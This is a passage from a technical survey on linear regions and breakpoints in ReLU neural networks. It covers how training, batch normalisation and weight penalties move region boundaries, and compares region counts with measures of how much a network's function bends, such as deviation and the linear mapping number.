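- with breakpoints at 1 and 2, each with a jump of 1;
- with a single breakpoint at 1.5 and a jump of 2;
- with many tiny jumps spread evenly between 1 and 2, which together approximate a parabola.

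All of these fit the data exactly and have the same norm. The data determine the total bend, its average position and the interval that contains it, but not the number of boundaries or their individual positions. This also helps explain why minimum-norm solutions are smooth in some theorems and straight-line interpolations in others. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) proved that one optimal set of weights gives straight-line interpolation, which does not rule out other optimal sets.

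Including the biases in the penalty makes the solution unique in this example. A jump c at position t then adds |c|·√(1 + t²) to the penalty. The three solutions have penalties of 3.65, 3.61 and 3.62, so the minimum is the solution with a single breakpoint at 1.5. This breakpoint lies halfway between two training inputs, which shows that a breakpoint can depend on the data without coinciding with a data point.

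Shevchenko and colleagues use a penalty of this kind, which includes the biases, and add a little Gaussian noise to each update. They study networks with one input and one very wide hidden layer, whose weights are scaled so that the breakpoints can move. They prove that as the noise goes to zero, the trained function becomes piecewise linear, with at most three breakpoints between neighbouring training inputs. The number of training points therefore limits the number of distinct breakpoints, even in a network with thousands of units.

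The limit arises for a similar reason to the single breakpoint at 1.5. Moving a breakpoint within the gap between two neighbouring training inputs does not change which training points the unit is on for. The benefit of placing a breakpoint at x is therefore linear in x, while the penalty follows the curve √(1 + x²). Large jumps can remain only where the line reaches the curve. There are at most three such places, counting both units that switch on to the right and units that switch on to the left. Three breakpoints are possible only if two lie exactly on the neighbouring training inputs and the third lies between them.

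At any fixed noise level above zero, the best distribution of weights is unique, and in the limit of infinite width and training time the network reaches it from any suitable random initialization. Shevchenko and colleagues could not prove that the piecewise-linear function in the zero-noise limit is also unique, but their simulations suggest it is. The proof also replaces ReLU with smooth, bounded approximations and takes several limits in a particular order.

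Even when the data determine the boundaries, a penalty on the weights and noise in the labels also affect where they go. Shevchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Williams and colleagues in which, without such a penalty, the changes of slope gather around some of the training points. In Shevchenko and colleagues' own simulations with 1,000 units, one network used two changes of slope where one would have been enough, unlike the networks with label noise that Blanc and colleagues studied.

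### Local complexity in deeper networks

The breakpoint theorems above cover networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks with many inputs, Patel and Montúfar analyse average boundary density instead of individual boundaries, using a version they call local complexity. They define it by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every hidden bias, taking the expected boundary area per unit of volume in a tiny ball around an input, and averaging this density over the data distribution. They count only boundaries where the output's gradient changes.

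The result is approximately a sum over the hidden units that have an open path to the output. Each unit contributes the length of its gradient times a probability density, as in Hanin and Rolnick's formula for random networks. But here the weights can be those of one trained network, and only the added noise is random.

The noise makes the measure less sensitive to the exact positions of boundaries, but it also makes the measure depend on which weights the network uses to represent its function. With σ = 0.1, a unit with one input and w = 1 contributes about 4 boundaries per unit of length at its breakpoint. If w and b become ten times smaller and the output weight ten times larger, the function and the breakpoint stay the same, but the contribution falls to 0.4 because the same noise spreads the breakpoint over a range ten times as wide. Local complexity can therefore fall during training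 because some weights have shrunk, even if no boundary has moved away from the data.

Patel and Montúfar relate local complexity to local rank, the average number of independent directions in which a layer's pre-activations change when the input changes slightly. The number of directions and the largest gradient together limit the total squared length of the gradients, and shorter gradients mean fewer boundaries per unit of distance. This gives an upper bound on local complexity in terms of local rank. A network that learns low-dimensional representations should therefore have few boundaries near its data, as long as its gradients do not grow. They also give a bound in the other direction, with error terms. Local rank and local complexity both fell sharply late in training in a network with four layers of 200 units that learned a map between two Gaussian distributions. Local rank behaved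 less simply on other data sets.

The link to optimisation is weaker. Patel and Montúfar bound local complexity by a power of the smallest parameter norm with which a network can compute the same function. Because rescaling a unit changes local complexity but not the function, the bound can only apply to weights close to that smallest norm. For training with weight decay, they draw on a theory in which a network first trains lazily and later enters a feature-learning phase. They show that local complexity changes little in the lazy phase of a shallow network. For the feature-learning phase, they give an informal bound that grows with log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would only double this bound. That theory assumes smooth networks, which ReLU networks are not. Patel and Montúfar say that the detailed training dynamics of local complexity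 remain an open problem.

### Batch normalisation: density near the data without labels

Batch normalisation, a standard component of many image networks, can concentrate boundaries near the training data even when the weights are random. A high density of boundaries there therefore does not necessarily show that the network has learned to make finer distinctions. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the pre-activation's mean over the current batch of training examples and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a trainable scale γ, initially 1, and adds a trainable shift β, initially 0.

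Suppose a first-layer unit with w = 1 and b = 0 receives a batch of three inputs, 10, 11 and 12. Without batch normalisation, the unit's boundary is at 0, far from all three. Subtracting the batch mean moves the boundary to 11. The original bias makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every pre-activation and to their mean.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, proved that with the unit's weights held fixed and β at zero, subtracting the mean gives the boundary the smallest possible total squared distance from the batch. The calculation uses no labels. They extended the argument to deeper layers, whose boundaries bend, and illustrated it with a random four-layer network in which the boundaries spread over the input space without batch normalisation and gathered around the data with it. Batch normalisation repositions the boundaries at initialisation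 and again before every gradient step (*On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, 2024).

Trained networks usually have nonzero shifts. In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed that a ReLU unit with shift β and scale γ then has its boundary |β/γ| standard deviations from the centre of the batch, measured along the unit's weight vector in the space of the layer's inputs. If β = 0.5 and γ = 1, the distance is half a standard deviation. Training can therefore move the boundary, but the distance it moves scales with the spread of the data.

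Qi and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on three two-dimensional data sets of 200 points each and counted every region in a window around the centre of the data. With 128 units, the networks averaged between 2,238 and 3,968 regions without batch normalisation, depending on the data set, and between 5,830 and 6,784 with it. The difference was also large for points scattered uniformly at random, so it did not require the data to have a particular shape.

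At least 95% of the extra regions at this width came from additional crossings between boundaries inside the window. Small shifts in the boundaries can add many crossings, and therefore many regions. When every β is zero, all 128 boundaries pass through the same point and make 256 regions. Shifting each boundary slightly can separate the crossings and produce up to 8,257 regions.

Qi and colleagues found that more boundaries cut through windows around the data when networks used batch normalisation, both on MNIST and on two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They do not prove that batch normalisation always increases this local count, which would require a theory of how the shifts, scales and ordinary biases develop during training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) also reports that batch normalisation brought boundaries closer to the training data in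 a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

Other methods can raise the density near the data without using labels. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, penalize large pre-activations early in training. Within a region, the distance from an input to a unit's boundary is the size of the pre-activation divided by the length of its gradient, so a smaller pre-activation means a closer boundary if the gradient keeps its length. On 500 random points in two classes, the penalty increased the number of regions, counted exactly.

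Networks with batch normalisation need a random-weight baseline that includes this effect. After training, they normally use running averages of the mean and variance instead of those of the current batch. These averages start at 0 and 1, so batch normalisation does almost nothing in an untrained network run in this mode. Accordingly, in Qi and colleagues' experiments, networks with and without it had the same number of regions before training. Batch statistics alone can move boundaries towards the data, but a comparison of such a network before and after training would attribute that movement to learning. A fairer baseline keeps the random weights but computes the means and variances from the training data.

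## Comparing networks before and after training

The most direct way to find out how training changes the boundaries is to count them at initialisation and again in the same places after training. Özkan and Hirsch did this with the breast-tumour data and found that an untrained network already has more boundaries between the classes than within one, and that training widens this gap. In other studies, the boundaries near the data became denser, sparser, or first one and then the other. Most of these results are consistent once we account for where in input space each study counted and how long its networks had trained.

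### More boundaries between classes, fewer within them

The tumour data set has 569 cases, 212 malignant and 357 benign. Özkan and Hirsch split it at random ten times, each time training on 70% of the cases and holding out the rest. On each split they trained five networks from different seeds for 300 full-batch updates. The networks classified about 97% of the held-out cases correctly.

They counted every switch of a hidden unit along straight segments between cases held out of training, so the changes were not confined to memorised examples. They used the same segments before and after training. As a control, they also counted switches along segments between random points that had the same spread as the data in each measurement but no relation to real cases. The table gives the average change in the number of switches over 50 networks of each shape, and breaks down the three-layer result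 by layer.

| Ends of the segment | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% | −27.3% | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% | −25.9% | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
| One of each | +18.6% | +15.5% | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

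For segments between real cases, the total count changed in the same direction in all 50 networks of each shape. In a separate run of 20 two-layer networks on a single split, the average count between classes rose from 70.7 to 85.7 while the count between malignant cases fell from 45.7 to 34.0, so the ratio rose from about 1.5 to 2.5. About 60% of each change came in the first 20 updates.

The first-layer figures are the easiest to interpret because a straight segment crosses a first-layer boundary at most once, and only if its ends lie on opposite sides. So the 7.6% rise means that more first-layer units were on for one case and off for the other when the classes differed. The first-layer count on the random segments did not change on average, so these boundaries had not simply moved towards the centre of the data or away from it. In later layers the boundaries bend and a segment can cross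 the same one several times, so changes in the count can come from extra crossings as well as from units that separate different cases.

The pattern held when Özkan and Hirsch varied the variance of the initial biases from 0.01 to 1 and the training length from 100 to 1,000 updates, but with a bias variance of 1, counts between classes rose by 34–41% while counts within classes fell by only 4–11%. Whether training mainly adds boundaries between classes or removes them within classes therefore depends partly on the initialization. They also tried layers of 128 units on one split, and the changes relative to the control were smaller than with 64. That would fit the tendency of wider networks to train more lazily, but two widths on one split are weak evidence.

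These results all come from one small data set. The ten splits reuse the same cases, so the agreement among the networks does not show how often other tasks would give the same result. It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the labels. Malignant and benign cases differ in their measurements, so the labels largely coincide with groups already in the data. The study did not train networks on randomly reassigned labels, which would show whether the boundaries follow the labels or the groups.

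### A small gap in an image classifier

Black and colleagues had looked for the same kind of pattern in 2022, in a much larger network, InceptionV1. They expected training to put more boundaries between dissimilar features than between similar ones, and they used image classes as a stand-in for features. For each pair of images, they recorded the activations in a hidden layer and compared the on/off states of the units from that layer to the output. They then counted the units whose states differed and divided that count by the distance between the two activation vectors.

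The division matters because images of different classes tend to have activations that lie further apart. Even if boundaries were spread evenly, the longer lines between these images would cross more of them, so a raw count would be higher for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class. However, the measure compares only the two ends of the line, so it misses a unit that switches on and off again in between.

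In the trained network, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes, while the untrained network showed no such gap. The difference was small enough that Black and colleagues started the vertical axis of their plot at 80% of the average density. It was highly significant (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but the test's 1,873 degrees of freedom require at least 1,876 pairs of images, and with that many pairs even a modest gap gives a tiny p-value. The p-value also doesn't account for variation between networks, because all the pairs went through the same trained network.

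The gap was larger in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feature each layer represents. Two photographs of dogs may share few of the lines and curves that earlier layers detect, but both contain fur and a dog's face, which later layers detect. The tumour networks also changed most in their last layer, although their task has no such hierarchy of visual features. Both cases could have a simpler explanation. A later boundary depends on all the layers before it, so it moves when any of them changes.

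Black and colleagues also measured density at points along curved paths from one image's activations to another's. In the example they plotted, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed several times, but they call this trend relatively weak. Averaged over 200 paths, density rose near the halfway point in early layers but was flatter in later ones. The larger class gap in later layers therefore does not seem to come from a concentration of boundaries halfway between two classes.

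### What happens when an activation grows or shrinks

In another experiment, Black and colleagues tested the proposal that region boundaries mark the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. They took the activations that an image produced in an early layer of InceptionV1 and multiplied them by a range of factors, starting from zero. If the proposal was right, the predicted class should have changed mainly where the boundaries were dense.

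The density peaked roughly halfway between zero and the original activations. It declined beyond the original activations, yet the predicted class kept changing there. Black and colleagues concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner end of the range. They found the same peak when they replaced the image's activations with Gaussian noise, so a dense shell of boundaries appears to surround the origin in every direction, closer in than the activations. Because the shell also appears in meaningless directions, it is poor evidence that its boundaries mark the limits of meanings.

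The untrained network had no shell. Training may have created the shell for a purpose, but it could also be a side effect of nonzero biases. Suppose a unit in the next layer has bias b and the original activations contribute a weighted sum m. Multiplying the activations by s makes the unit's pre-activation sm + b, which is zero at s = −b/m. A unit with m = 2 and b = −1 switches at s = 0.5, in the middle of the shell. If b = 0, it switches only at s = 0.

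Many networks start with all their biases at zero. In such a network, multiplying the activations by any positive number leaves every unit in its original state, so no shell can appear. The difference between the trained and untrained networks might then show only that training had produced nonzero biases. (For a network with batch normalisation, the same applies to its shifts and running means.)

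The untrained network was also an awkward control because it produced almost the same output for different images. Black and colleagues suspected a problem with their version of InceptionV1, perhaps in its batch normalisation, but did not investigate. Later layers that respond in nearly the same way to every image can hardly show a difference between classes. If the density comparison used a network with this defect, the absence of a class gap before training is weaker evidence than it seems.

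### Density near the data over long training

Both of these studies compare networks at initialisation and at the end of training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, by Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, instead follows the density throughout training, and continues long after the network has fitted its training data. The title refers to grokking, an improvement on new data that comes well after the training error has nearly reached zero.

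Humayun and colleagues estimate the density at an input by building a small neighbourhood around it:

1. They choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Along each direction they mark two points, one on either side of the input and usually 0.005 away from it. These 50 points are the corners of the neighbourhood.
3. They run the corners through the network and count the units whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others. The boundary of each such unit must pass through the neighbourhood.

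In an example with only two directions, a first-layer unit has pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1. At the point (0.5, 0.498) its pre-activation is −0.002, and at the corner (0.505, 0.498) it is 0.003, so the unit counts because the sign changes. At (0.5, 0.49) the pre-activation is −0.01 and no corner raises it above −0.005, so the unit does not count there.

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant does not change these signs, so the count does not fall merely because weights shrink, whereas Patel and Montúfar's noise-based measure can. The count is less exact in later layers, where the method assumes the neighbourhood still has straight sides between its corners. Humayun and colleagues found little distortion in a convolutional network when the radius was at most 0.014. In a small fully connected network, the estimate rose and fell with an exact count of the regions.

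In most of their experiments, the density around the data first fell, then rose until the network had roughly fitted the training data, and then fell again. In a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall began after about 10,000 updates of 200 images each, when the network had been trained on every image about 2,000 times. The density followed a similar pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a small language model with GELU units trained on Shakespeare. The first fall did not appear in networks whose initial weights were eight times their usual size, and it was barely visible in narrow networks.

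During the last phase, the density also fell around random points in the input space, so the boundaries had to be moving somewhere outside the sampled neighbourhoods. To find them, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam, a program that computes the exact boundaries on a two-dimensional slice of input space. They placed the slice through three training images and computed the boundaries at several stages of training. Late in training, many boundaries had collected around the decision boundary, leaving larger regions around the images.

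After 95,381 updates, one MNIST network with enlarged initial weights had 123,156 and 88,362 linear regions in two patches near the decision boundary. Two patches of the same area away from the decision boundary had 33,273 and 32,018. The largest count is 3.7 times the larger count away from the decision boundary. But the number of regions in a patch grows roughly with the square of the number of region boundaries that cross it, so only about 1.9 times as many region boundaries would produce this difference.

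An untrained network could produce part of that difference. Suppose two images are equally far from the origin and lie in perpendicular directions from it. If the biases are small, Özkan and Hirsch's formula for random networks predicts that the density of boundaries along the line between the images is twice as high at the midpoint as at either image. The decision boundary often passes somewhere between images of different classes, where a random network's density is already high. Humayun and colleagues give no counts for the four patches at initialisation, so we cannot subtract this baseline. Their pictures of the same slice at different times are better evidence that boundaries moved, because the location stays fixed.

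A classifier's scores change quickly near the decision boundary and can stay almost linear elsewhere, so linear pieces are most useful near the boundary. Vaintrob's argument that the density of pieces follows curvature also predicts that they will concentrate there, but not when they will move. Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of why the move happens so late in training.

The boundaries can move even when the labels are meaningless. When Humayun and colleagues gave MNIST images random labels, the density still rose and later fell. Giving the network more randomly labelled images to memorise made the rise last longer and the boundaries move later, whereas adding correctly labelled images made them move earlier.

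The last fall in density also came before an improvement in the networks' resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. Larger regions around the data might explain that improvement, since a small change to an input would then cross fewer boundaries. But the evidence is based on timing across training runs, and other properties of the networks were also changing. Batch normalisation weakened or prevented the move. In a ResNet18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) trained with it on ImageNet, density around the test images kept rising.

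### Counts that rise, with and without labels

Some networks end training with more boundaries near the data than they had at initialisation. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) shifted a training image to eight positions around a circle with a radius of four pixels, joined the shifted copies with straight lines to make a closed path, and counted the regions along it. They did this for 1,024 images, before and after training, and averaged the results over three training runs.

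The table shows the share of paths that crossed more regions after training. Data augmentation here means training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | VGG8 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, no augmentation | 100% | 79% |
| Correct labels, with augmentation | 100% | 99% |
| 20% noisy labels | 100% | 82% |
| 60% noisy labels | 99% | 99% |
| 100% noisy labels | 96% | 94% |

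VGG8, a convolutional network with eight layers, also had more regions on every path after Gamba and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100. The count rose above the random-weight baseline even when all the training labels were noise, so a higher count near the images does not show that the network has learned meaningful categories. These shares measure only how often the count rose, not by how much.

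Self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels, is another way to separate the effect of labels from that of training. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same encoder with seven methods for 100 passes each. On MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), they counted regions with SplineCam on a slice through three images from different classes.

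Two of their methods, SimCLR and SupCon, pull the representations of some images together and push others apart. SimCLR pulls together altered copies of the same image, while SupCon uses the labels to pull together all images of a class. On MNIST, SimCLR ended with 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy, and SupCon with 11,349 regions and 85.6% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, SimCLR ended with 8,080 regions and 75.7% accuracy, and SupCon with 40,988 regions and 80.7% accuracy.

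These numbers fit the idea that labels add boundaries between classes, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels. SimCLR had an additional output network during training, and the two methods used different settings for how sharply the loss distinguishes similar images. MoCo, which also works without labels, reached 8,731 regions on MNIST, more than the 7,365 reached by one method that uses labels. Muthivhi and van Zyl report only one count for each method and data set, with no spread across seeds. They also describe the changes during training inconsistently. In the text, supervised counts rise quickly and then dip, but in a figure caption the dip comes first.

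They also deliberately broke one self-supervised method by removing a component that normally stops the network from giving every image the same representation. After about 150 updates, only about 5% of the initial regions were left. The spread of the representations, whose shrinking is the usual warning sign, did not begin to decline steadily until about update 400. A sharp fall in the number of regions may therefore reflect either a simpler solution or a network that is learning nothing useful.

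The same caution applies to *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trained small fully connected networks on randomly labeled points and used the number of points as a measure of difficulty. Exact counts of linear regions within a fixed part of the input space fell sharply as the tasks became harder. In the hardest cases, the networks often also failed to form a useful decision boundary.

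The networks' capacity did not limit their region counts. Whatever the task, a ReLU network with two layers of 64 units can cut a line into at most 65 × 65 = 4,225 pieces, according to a bound they prove. The networks in the hardest cases seem to have used few of their possible regions because training did not find a good solution. Since many of these networks had trouble fitting their labels, their low counts need not conflict with the higher counts that Gamba and colleagues found in networks trained to fit every noisy label.

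### Why the counts disagree

The number of regions along lines through the origin hardly changed during training in Hanin and Rolnick's networks, although training moved boundaries in other experiments. A simplified case shows how several of these findings can hold for the same network.

Suppose a network with one input has 100 breakpoints spread evenly between 0 and 10. Inputs of class A lie between 1 and 3, and inputs of class B lie between 7 and 9. Each class's range therefore contains 20 breakpoints, and the gap between them contains 40. Suppose training then moves half of each class's breakpoints into the gap and spreads them evenly there.

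| Where we count | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole line, 0 to 10 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Across class A, 1 to 3 | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| From the middle of A to the middle of B, 2 to 8 | 60 | 70 | +17% |
| Gap between the classes, 3 to 7 | 40 | 60 | +50% |

Someone who counted boundaries along the whole line would conclude that training had changed nothing, while someone who counted only around the data would conclude that it had removed half of them. Özkan and Hirsch's segments correspond to the second and third rows, and the late phase in Humayun and colleagues' experiments corresponds to the second and fourth.

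Training length accounts for another part of the disagreement. Hanin and Rolnick stopped after 20 passes through the data, whereas the final drop in density in the small MNIST network began after about 2,000. That network had only 1,000 training images, so the difference in updates is smaller than the difference in passes suggests. Gamba and colleagues trained their networks with noisy labels until they fitted every training example. In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, the density around the data peaks at roughly this point. A comparison with initialisation would show a rise then, but could show a fall much later.

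The tumour networks are harder to place in this sequence. Their counts within each class fell from the start, with no intermediate rise. But those counts were taken along long segments between two cases, while Humayun and colleagues used tiny neighbourhoods. The count along a whole segment can fall even if the boundaries near its ends become denser. The most direct check would be to apply both measures to the same networks throughout training, which no study has yet done.

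Architecture and the choice of path also affect the count. The constant counts come from fully connected networks and infinite lines, where the number of first-layer crossings is fixed, whereas Gamba and colleagues used convolutional networks and short closed paths, where training can change it. Batch normalisation can also move boundaries towards the data regardless of the labels, so a higher count after training in a network that uses it may have more than one cause.

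### Why a pattern in the averages does not give single boundaries a meaning

The results from tumour data and InceptionV1 are good evidence that training can rearrange boundaries in a way that depends on how inputs relate to the classes. The tumour study is stronger because it has an accurate prediction for untrained networks and repeats the comparison over 50 networks of each shape. However, the measured redistribution is an average over many units and pairs of inputs, and very different changes to individual boundaries could produce the same average.

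In the first layer of the three-layer tumour networks, for example, a segment between a malignant and a benign case crosses roughly 36 of the 64 boundaries before training, so a typical unit separates about 56% of such pairs. After training, the total is 7.6% higher, at about 39. This rise could mean that six units now separate every malignant case from every benign one while the other 58 are unchanged, or that all 64 boundaries have tilted slightly and each now separates about 60% of the pairs.

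In the first case, the boundaries of the six units would have a clear meaning. In the second, one could infer little about the diagnosis from any single boundary, although the layer as a whole would distinguish the classes better than before training. The reported averages are consistent with both possibilities. To distinguish them, one would have to record which pairs of cases each unit's boundary separates before and after training.

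## Counting boundaries against measuring how much the function bends

An approximation of the sine curve between 0 and π with 10 straight pieces of equal width has 9 breakpoints, and one with 100 pieces has 99. The total bend, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in slope, is almost the same for both, at 1.967 for the first and 1.9997 for the second. Both are close to 2, the total change in the curve's own slope. The 90 extra breakpoints reduce the largest error from about 0.012 to 0.00012, but they add hardly any bend because the average change in slope at a breakpoint falls from 0.22 to 0.02.

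*Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting* (2023) uses this total as a measure of complexity for piecewise-linear functions of one variable. As the best piecewise-linear approximations to a curve get finer, the total converges to the total variation of the curve's slope, the combined size of all the slope's rises and falls. In one dimension, the number of breakpoints therefore mainly reflects how finely a network divides its function into linear pieces, while the total bend reflects the function itself. A rise in the number of regions during training could mean either a more complicated function or the same function in smaller pieces.

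### Weighting each boundary by its jump

With more than one input, a piece of boundary has an area as well as a gradient jump. Aziznejad, Campos and Unser (2021), in *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation*, multiply the two. For a piecewise-linear function, their measure is the length of the gradient jump across each flat piece of boundary, times the area of that piece, added up over all the pieces. (With two inputs, the "area" is a length.)

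The function 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.01·ReLU(x1 − x2), used earlier to illustrate the gradient jump, has two boundaries that cross at (0.5, 0.5). Each boundary is 2 units long inside a disc of radius 1 around that point. The first contributes its gradient jump times its length, 2.83 × 2 = 5.66, to the total, and the second contributes 0.014 × 2 = 0.03. Deleting the second boundary would halve the number of regions but lower the total by only half a percent.

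Aziznejad and colleagues describe the measure as a relaxation of the region count that weights each boundary by its jump instead of counting each as one. For smooth functions, it adds up the size of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) over the input space, so it also works for networks with GELU units, which have no exact regions to count.

The agreement between a curve and its drawings is less exact in two dimensions. Suppose we approximate the surface x1·x2 by joining its values on a fine square grid and cutting each square along a diagonal into two flat triangles. The jump-weighted total is then 4 per unit of area, however fine the grid is. If we turn the grid by 45°, so that its lines follow the directions of greatest curvature, the total is 2. Both drawings approach the same surface as the grid gets finer, but the first has small corrugations that become more numerous as fast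 as they become shallower. With several inputs, a jump-weighted total can therefore still depend on how the regions are arranged.

### Density and deviation in image classifiers

Gamba and colleagues counted regions on closed paths through shifted copies of CIFAR images and measured how far the networks' outputs departed from a straight line on the same paths. Their results are the clearest evidence that the number of regions in a trained network is not a reliable measure of how much its function bends.

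Sampling a line at fixed steps can miss small regions, so Gamba and colleagues calculated where each region ended. While the activation pattern stays the same, every unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the distance travelled, so they could calculate the distance at which it would reach zero. Their algorithm moves to the nearest of these zero points, updates the activation pattern and repeats the calculation until it reaches the region at the end of the line. For numerical stability, it moves at least a small minimum distance each time. About 2% of the regions they found were no longer than this minimum.

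Gamba and colleagues measured bending by absolute deviation, the area between the network's output along a segment and the straight line that joins the outputs at the two ends. For the two drawings of the sine curve, the deviation is 1.984 and 1.9998, so it also hardly depends on the number of pieces. A classifier has one deviation for each class score, so they took the length of the vector of these deviations.

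However, deviation and total bend are different quantities. A single tent on the interval from 0 to 1, with slopes of 1 and −1, has a total bend of 2 and a deviation of 0.25. A row of 100 small tents with the same slopes on the same interval has a total bend of 398 but a deviation of 0.0025. Total bend reflects fine ripples as well as the large, slow departures from a straight line that mostly determine deviation.

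Within each network, Gamba and colleagues ranked 1,024 paths by the number of regions they crossed and again by their deviation. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlations ranged from −0.15, for VGG8 trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, to 0.27, for ResNet18 trained on entirely random ones. On paths near the data, the number of regions crossed is therefore a poor predictor of how much the function bends along one path compared with another.

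They also compared networks trained in different ways, path by path. The table gives the share of paths on which the network trained in the first way had the higher value, averaged over three training runs on CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | Network | Higher deviation | More regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels against correct labels | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
| | ResNet18 | 100% | 95% |
| 60% noisy labels against correct labels | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
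| | ResNet18 | 100% | 86% |
| 100% noisy labels against correct labels | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
| | ResNet18 | 100% | 100% |
| No data augmentation against augmentation | VGG8 | 98% | 66% |
| | ResNet18 | 100% | 3% |

Noisy labels are harder to fit, because the network has to give similar images different classes. Deviation increased almost throughout as Gamba and colleagues added noise, although it did not separate 40% from 60% noise in VGG8, or 60% from 80% in ResNet18. Density went up with noise in ResNet18 and down in VGG8, so someone who used it to judge which task was harder would get opposite answers from the two architectures. (The 66% for VGG8 in the table is also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across the three runs.)

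Part of the rise in deviation could reflect larger outputs. Doubling the weights of a classifier's output layer doubles every gradient jump and every deviation but leaves the boundaries and predicted classes unchanged. The networks with noisy labels had to fit every label, whereas Gamba and colleagues used weight decay, which tends to keep outputs small, on the networks with correct labels and stopped training them once the loss was low enough. Differences in output size do not affect the rank correlations, which compare paths within one network, and cannot explain why density moved in opposite directions. But comparing deviation between networks would be more convincing if each deviation were divided by the typical spread of that network's scores.

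### More regions in wider networks, and less bending

The contrast between the two measures is sharpest when network width varies. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks at eight widths, from 1 to 64 channels in the first block, on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Networks with up to 4 channels could not fit the noise and misclassified more than 30% of the training images. The narrowest networks to fit every training label had 16 channels, a width known as the interpolation threshold, and test error peaked there. In wider networks test error fell again, a pattern called double descent.

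Deviation followed the test error beyond the threshold. It was low in the narrowest networks, peaked at 16 channels and then declined, while the number of regions kept rising up to 64 channels. Beyond the threshold, wider networks therefore had more regions along the same paths but smaller departures from a straight line, so the affine functions in neighbouring regions had become more alike. The drawings of the sine curve with 10 and 100 pieces differ in the same way.

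Across all of Gamba and colleagues' training settings, networks with the same density had widely different test errors, and deviation was a better guide to test error. They nevertheless present deviation as a benchmark for judging density, not as a new predictor of performance on unseen data. Deviation describes one path at a time, and the result depends on which paths one chooses.

### Merging regions that do nearly the same thing

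Another way to avoid counting redundant boundaries is to treat two inputs as belonging together whenever the network is nearly affine between them. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, turned this idea into a measure that they call the linear mapping number. It works for any activation function, and they calculate it as follows:

1. They take a set of inputs and move in a straight line from each input to every other, recording the outputs at 21 points.
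2. For each output, they compute r², the share of its variation along the line that a straight-line fit explains. They average r² over the outputs to get one number for the pair.
3. They put these numbers in a square table with one row and one column per input, and find the table's eigenvalues. They divide the size of each eigenvalue by the sum of all the sizes, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities.
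4. They compute the entropy of these shares in bits and raise 2 to that power.

If six inputs form three pairs, with r² equal to 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, the table has three eigenvalues of 2 and three of 0. The nonzero eigenvalues each have a share of one third, and the linear mapping number is 3. Groups of four, one and one give shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and a linear mapping number of 2.4, so small groups count for less. Two inputs can have a thousand boundaries between them and still fall in the same group if the output between them is nearly straight.

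However, r² depends on the shape of a change, not its size. An output that rises and falls back symmetrically scores 0, however small the hump is. An output that jumps from one constant level to another halfway along the line scores about 0.75, so a sudden jump counts as closer to linear than a faint hump.

Liu and colleagues used the linear mapping number to study grokking, the late improvement on unseen data described earlier. They trained small networks with smooth activations on three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and the bitwise comparison (XOR) of two five-digit binary numbers. After each network had fitted its training data but before it did well on new examples, the linear mapping number from the first hidden layer to the output fell steadily. Its relationship with the test loss was closer to linear than that of the overall size of the weights.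 The choice of layer matters, though, because the number measured from the second hidden layer levelled off soon after the network had fitted its training data.

In the XOR task, the number rose for a while after the network had learned to generalise, then fell, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had four cases to handle for each of the five digits, or three if it treated (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike. These turning points are a striking match for 5 × 3 and 5 × 4, but they did not examine the network's workings to confirm the explanation.

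Measures of complexity that do not use region boundaries show a similar pattern, in which networks become simpler late in training. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) removes detail from a network's weights that does not affect what the network does, then compresses the weights and uses the file size to estimate complexity. This size rose as networks memorised their training data and fell as they began to generalise. In networks trained without regularisation, it never fell and the networks never generalised.

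### Are useful region statistics stand-ins for curvature?

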